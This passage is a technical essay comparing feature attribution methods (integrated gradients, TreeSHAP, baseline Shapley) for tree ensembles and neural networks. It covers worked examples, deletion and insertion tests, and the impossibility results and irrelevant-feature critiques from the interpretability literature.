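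GIG's attributions clustered near −0.5 for the lower oval, 0 for the overlap and 0.5 for the upper oval. TreeExplainer's attributions followed this pattern less closely. Merrill and colleagues concluded that GIG better captures the structure of the data.

This is a weak criterion, because a useless method could do well on it. A method that ignored the features and gave each one half the difference in score would separate the three regions as well as the score does, since the score is low in one oval, near zero in the overlap and high in the other. A method that correctly found different reasons for two points in the same oval would do worse on this criterion.

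Some of the difference could also come from the value function instead of the path, because the TreeSHAP paper that Merrill and colleagues cite describes the path-dependent version. Ward and colleagues later cited the ovals as an example in which straight-line attributions averaged over many baselines come close to Shapley values.

### Agreement on house prices

Hentschel compared the global importance that TreeIG and TreeSHAP gave to features in the boosted model of Ames house prices. A feature's global importance is its share of the total credit over all 2,930 houses, with the yes-or-no columns for each category grouped together. Both methods gave high importance to overall quality, living area and year built.

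TreeIG and TreeSHAP ranked the features almost identically. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the features, is 0.98 in the paper's text and 1.00 in its figure. The Pearson correlation, which also reflects the sizes of the attributions, was 0.93. TreeIG took 0.0082 seconds for all the houses and TreeSHAP took 0.033, although TreeIG runs in Python and TreeSHAP is compiled code. Both are fast enough on a model like this one that speed is no reason to prefer either.

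Global agreement says little about single predictions, because differences can cancel in the average. In the two-feature tree with baseline (0, 0), take one applicant at (0.4, 1) and another at (1, 1):

| Explained input | Crossing sum | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 1) | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |
| Average | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

The global importances match perfectly, but the methods disagree about both applicants. The Ames results don't show whether the methods also disagree about individual houses. They may agree on each house, as they would if the model were close to a sum of one-feature functions. Comparing the attributions house by house would answer the question. Belahcen and Mussard's credit-risk study did compare individual applicants and found some disagreement.

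### Separating the model from the method

Analysts often use TreeSHAP for boosted trees and IG for neural networks. If they fit both models to the same data and compare the explanations, they change the model and the method together, and the result can mislead in either direction. Suppose a network learns the smooth function $x_1x_2$ exactly, while a very coarse tree fitted to the same data turns out to be the two-feature tree. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the attributions are:

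| Model | Baseline Shapley | IG |
|---|---|---|
| Network | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Tree | (½, ½) | (0, 1) |

The choice of method matters greatly for the tree, but comparing only the tree's Shapley values with the network's IG attributions could hide this, because the two agree. To separate the effect of the method from that of the model, a study needs to apply both methods to both models. The crossing sum now makes IG for the tree easy to compute.

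Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, filled in the network row by running SHAP and IG on the same neural networks. The SHAP version was DeepExplainer, which approximates Shapley values for networks. Katakam generated three datasets with 20 features each, of which only five or six affected the class, and calculated what the attributions should be from the formulas that generated the data. The table shows the average rank correlation with those attributions and the share of credit that went to irrelevant features:

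| Task | SHAP correlation | IG correlation | SHAP credit to noise | IG credit to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.64 | 0.56 | 16.0% | 24.5% |
| Sparse nonlinear | 0.51 | 0.40 | 40.9% | 45.3% |
| Interaction | 0.47 | 0.43 | 49.6% | 52.6% |

SHAP did better on all three tasks, but the methods also used different baselines. SHAP used 200 background rows, while IG used a single baseline, the mean of the training data. For linear class scores, exact Shapley values and IG are identical when the mean of the background rows equals the IG baseline. The gap on the linear task must therefore come from nonlinearity in the network, the different baselines or errors in the approximations.

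Katakam's "correct" attributions favor neither SHAP nor integrated gradients (IG) in principle. Each is the slope of the true score at the explained input, multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean. On nonlinear tasks, this is a third attribution method with a different target from both SHAP and IG. These attributions also describe the function that generated the data, which the network learned only imperfectly.

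On real data the advantage disappeared. Katakam took the features that each method ranked highest, replaced them with their means, retrained the network and measured how fast its accuracy fell. IG's ranking did slightly better on census incomes and SHAP's on credit card defaults, but the areas under the two accuracy curves differed by less than 0.01 on both datasets. This test also averages attributions over many rows, so it can miss disagreement on single predictions.

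Katakam's results are for networks, while the three experiments above used trees. The studies also used different data, so combining their numbers can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the method.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Real datasets don't include correct attributions to compare against, so researchers often score a method by changing features in the order it ranks them. For an image classifier, a deletion test blacks out the most important pixels first and checks how fast the model's confidence falls. An insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first.

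Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, adapted the tests to models that predict a quantity. Starting from one input, a program switches the features to their values in another input, one at a time. In the insertion test it begins with the features that should raise the output most. If $z_j$ is the input after $j$ switches, the score is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{n} f(z_j)-\frac{n+1}{2}\bigl[f(z_0)+f(z_n)\bigr]$$

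This score compares the output curve with a straight line between its two ends, so a ranking that raises the output early scores high. The deletion test starts with the features that should lower the output most, and a ranking scores high if the output falls early.

For the two-feature tree, the output goes 0, 0, 1 as the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), whichever feature switches first. Every ranking therefore scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the test can't distinguish the attribution (0, 1) from (½, ½) or even from (1, 0). The score is negative because the output rises only once both features have switched, not because the ranking is bad. For a model without interactions, a random ranking scores zero on average.

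Between the two ends, the program evaluates the same hybrid inputs that baseline Shapley uses, which gives Shapley values an advantage over IG. For the earlier tree, which outputs 1 only when $0.4\le x_1<0.8$ and $x_2\ge 0.6$, the crossing sum gives −1 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. But the output is 0 at both ends and at both hybrids, so the test scores every ranking at zero.

The Shapley ranking doesn't always score best, as Hama and colleagues proved with three features. Suppose the output starts at 0 and switching the features individually adds 3, 2 and 1, but switching both of the first two adds 1.5 less than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley values are then 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Switching the features in that order gives outputs of 0, 3, 3.5 and 4.5, which sum to 11. Switching the third feature before the second gives 0, 3, 4 and 4.5, which sum to 11.5, a better score. The Shapley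 values divide the loss of 1.5 equally between the first two features, but the loss lowers the test's sum only once both have been switched, so switching the second feature last raises the score.

The replacement values can decide the outcome. Consider a deletion test for the applicant at (1, 1), whose output is 1:

| Replacement values | Output without $x_1$ | Output without $x_2$ | Ranking that wins |
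|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | neither |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | $x_2$ first |
| (0.2, 0.7) | 0 | 1 | $x_1$ first |

With baseline (0, 0), the crossing sum ranks $x_2$ first. This method wins the comparison if the test replaces features with 0.5, the mean for uniform data, and loses if the replacement values come from a person at (0.2, 0.7), although the model and the attributions are the same in both cases. Tests on images have similar problems. Hama and colleagues report that inserting an oval patch of real pixels into a plain gray image might cause a classifier to label it a balloon.

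In their 2023 paper, Hama and colleagues showed how far this can go on data from electron collisions at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. They explained one neural network with 16 features and scored the rankings in two ways. The interventional test switched features between two real collisions. The conditional test never created a hybrid. It tracked the average prediction over real collisions that resembled the explained one on the features chosen so far. The insertion scores were:

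| Method | Conditional test | Interventional test |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort Shapley | 10.2 | 5.8 |
| IG | 2.3 | 18.3 |

Each method did best on the test that resembled its own definition, and the gap between methods is wide in both columns. The columns aren't on the same scale, because the interventional test used pairs of collisions chosen for having very different predictions. Hama and colleagues recognize that the conditional test can be considered unfair to IG.

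Kernel SHAP, which also relies on hybrid inputs, scored 18.5 on the interventional test, only slightly above IG. The 2022 paper also found Kernel SHAP slightly better than IG for house prices in Bangalore, but IG was much faster. These results may not carry over to trees. All but two of the features in the Bangalore data are yes-or-no, and the network had meaningful slopes for inputs between 0 and 1. In a tree, such features usually cross their thresholds together, and the corner rule would bring IG closer to Shapley values.

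A deletion or insertion score measures how well a ranking of features predicts the effect of replacing their values in one particular way. It is useful if someone intends to make that replacement. It can't show which method divides the credit correctly, because it depends only on the order of the attributions, not their sizes.

### Attributions and the effect of changing a feature

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive attribution for income can be useless for inferring whether a higher income would raise the score, although people often read it as a sign that it would. Their theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity, including SHAP and IG.

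Suppose someone uses a feature's attribution to decide between two ways the model might behave near the explained input, such as rising or falling as the feature increases. The theorem shows that the worst-case success rates for the two kinds of model add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

Three small trees show why. Each uses only income, the baseline is 20,000 dollars, and the explained applicant earns 50,000:

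| Tree | Score at 20,000 | Score at 50,000 | Score at 53,000 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Because of completeness, every method gives income an attribution of 1 in all three trees, but earning 3,000 dollars more leaves the score unchanged in the first tree, lowers it in the second and raises it in the third. The attribution describes the difference from the baseline and contains no information about how the score changes just above an income of 50,000 dollars.

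The theorem as stated requires models that can represent continuous, piecewise-linear functions, which trees cannot do exactly. The same argument works with step functions, which trees can represent, as the example shows.

A worst-case result does not show whether attributions help with typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether they could use attributions to determine which way to move a feature, and whether the output responded to it at all. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing on both tasks. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the explained input, such as the gradient, sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

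Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly instead of relying on attributions. This works especially well for trees because, when only one feature varies, an ensemble's output can change only at its thresholds for that feature. Evaluating the model once in each interval those thresholds define therefore finds every effect of changing the feature. An applicant who asks how much more income would lead to approval should get this calculation rather than an attribution.

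### High credit for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) show in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that for some classifiers, Shapley values give irrelevant features more importance than relevant ones. They call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever the other features are.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any set of four or more yes-or-no features, there is a function and an input for which an irrelevant feature has a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one.

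If the output can be any number, a tree with three leaves is enough:

```
x1 = yes ?
  yes -> 1
  no  -> x2 = yes ?
           no  -> 4
           yes -> 0
```

Suppose all four combinations of the two features are equally common, and the explained input has "yes" for both. Its score is 1, and $x_1$ alone guarantees that, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. The mean score is 1.5 when neither feature is known, 1 when only $x_1$ is known and 0.5 when only $x_2$ is known. The Shapley values are

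$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-1.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.5-1.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=-0.5$$

The feature that determines the score gets nothing, and the irrelevant one gets all the credit.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that these numbers correctly measure something else, which is how much learning each feature changes the expected score, averaged over the orders in which the features can be learned. Learning $x_2$ first lowers the expected score by 1. Learning $x_1$ lowers it by 0.5 if $x_1$ comes first and raises it by 0.5 if it comes second, so its two effects cancel. Calling $x_2$ irrelevant assumes that $x_1$ is already known, while the Shapley value also counts the orders in which it isn't. The objection is still a good reason not to read a Shapley ranking as a list of what guaranteed the prediction, or a value of zero as proof that a feature played no part.

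For binary features with thresholds at 0.5, the crossing sum with the corner rule equals baseline Shapley for every baseline. Averaging over the same data therefore gives (0, −0.5) again, so the result is no reason to switch to integrated gradients.

The choice of background data can help more. In the two-feature tree, failing the $x_1$ test guarantees a refusal, so $x_2$ is irrelevant for the applicant at (0, 1). Comparing this applicant with the whole population still gives $x_2$ credit, but comparing them only with approved applicants gives it none.
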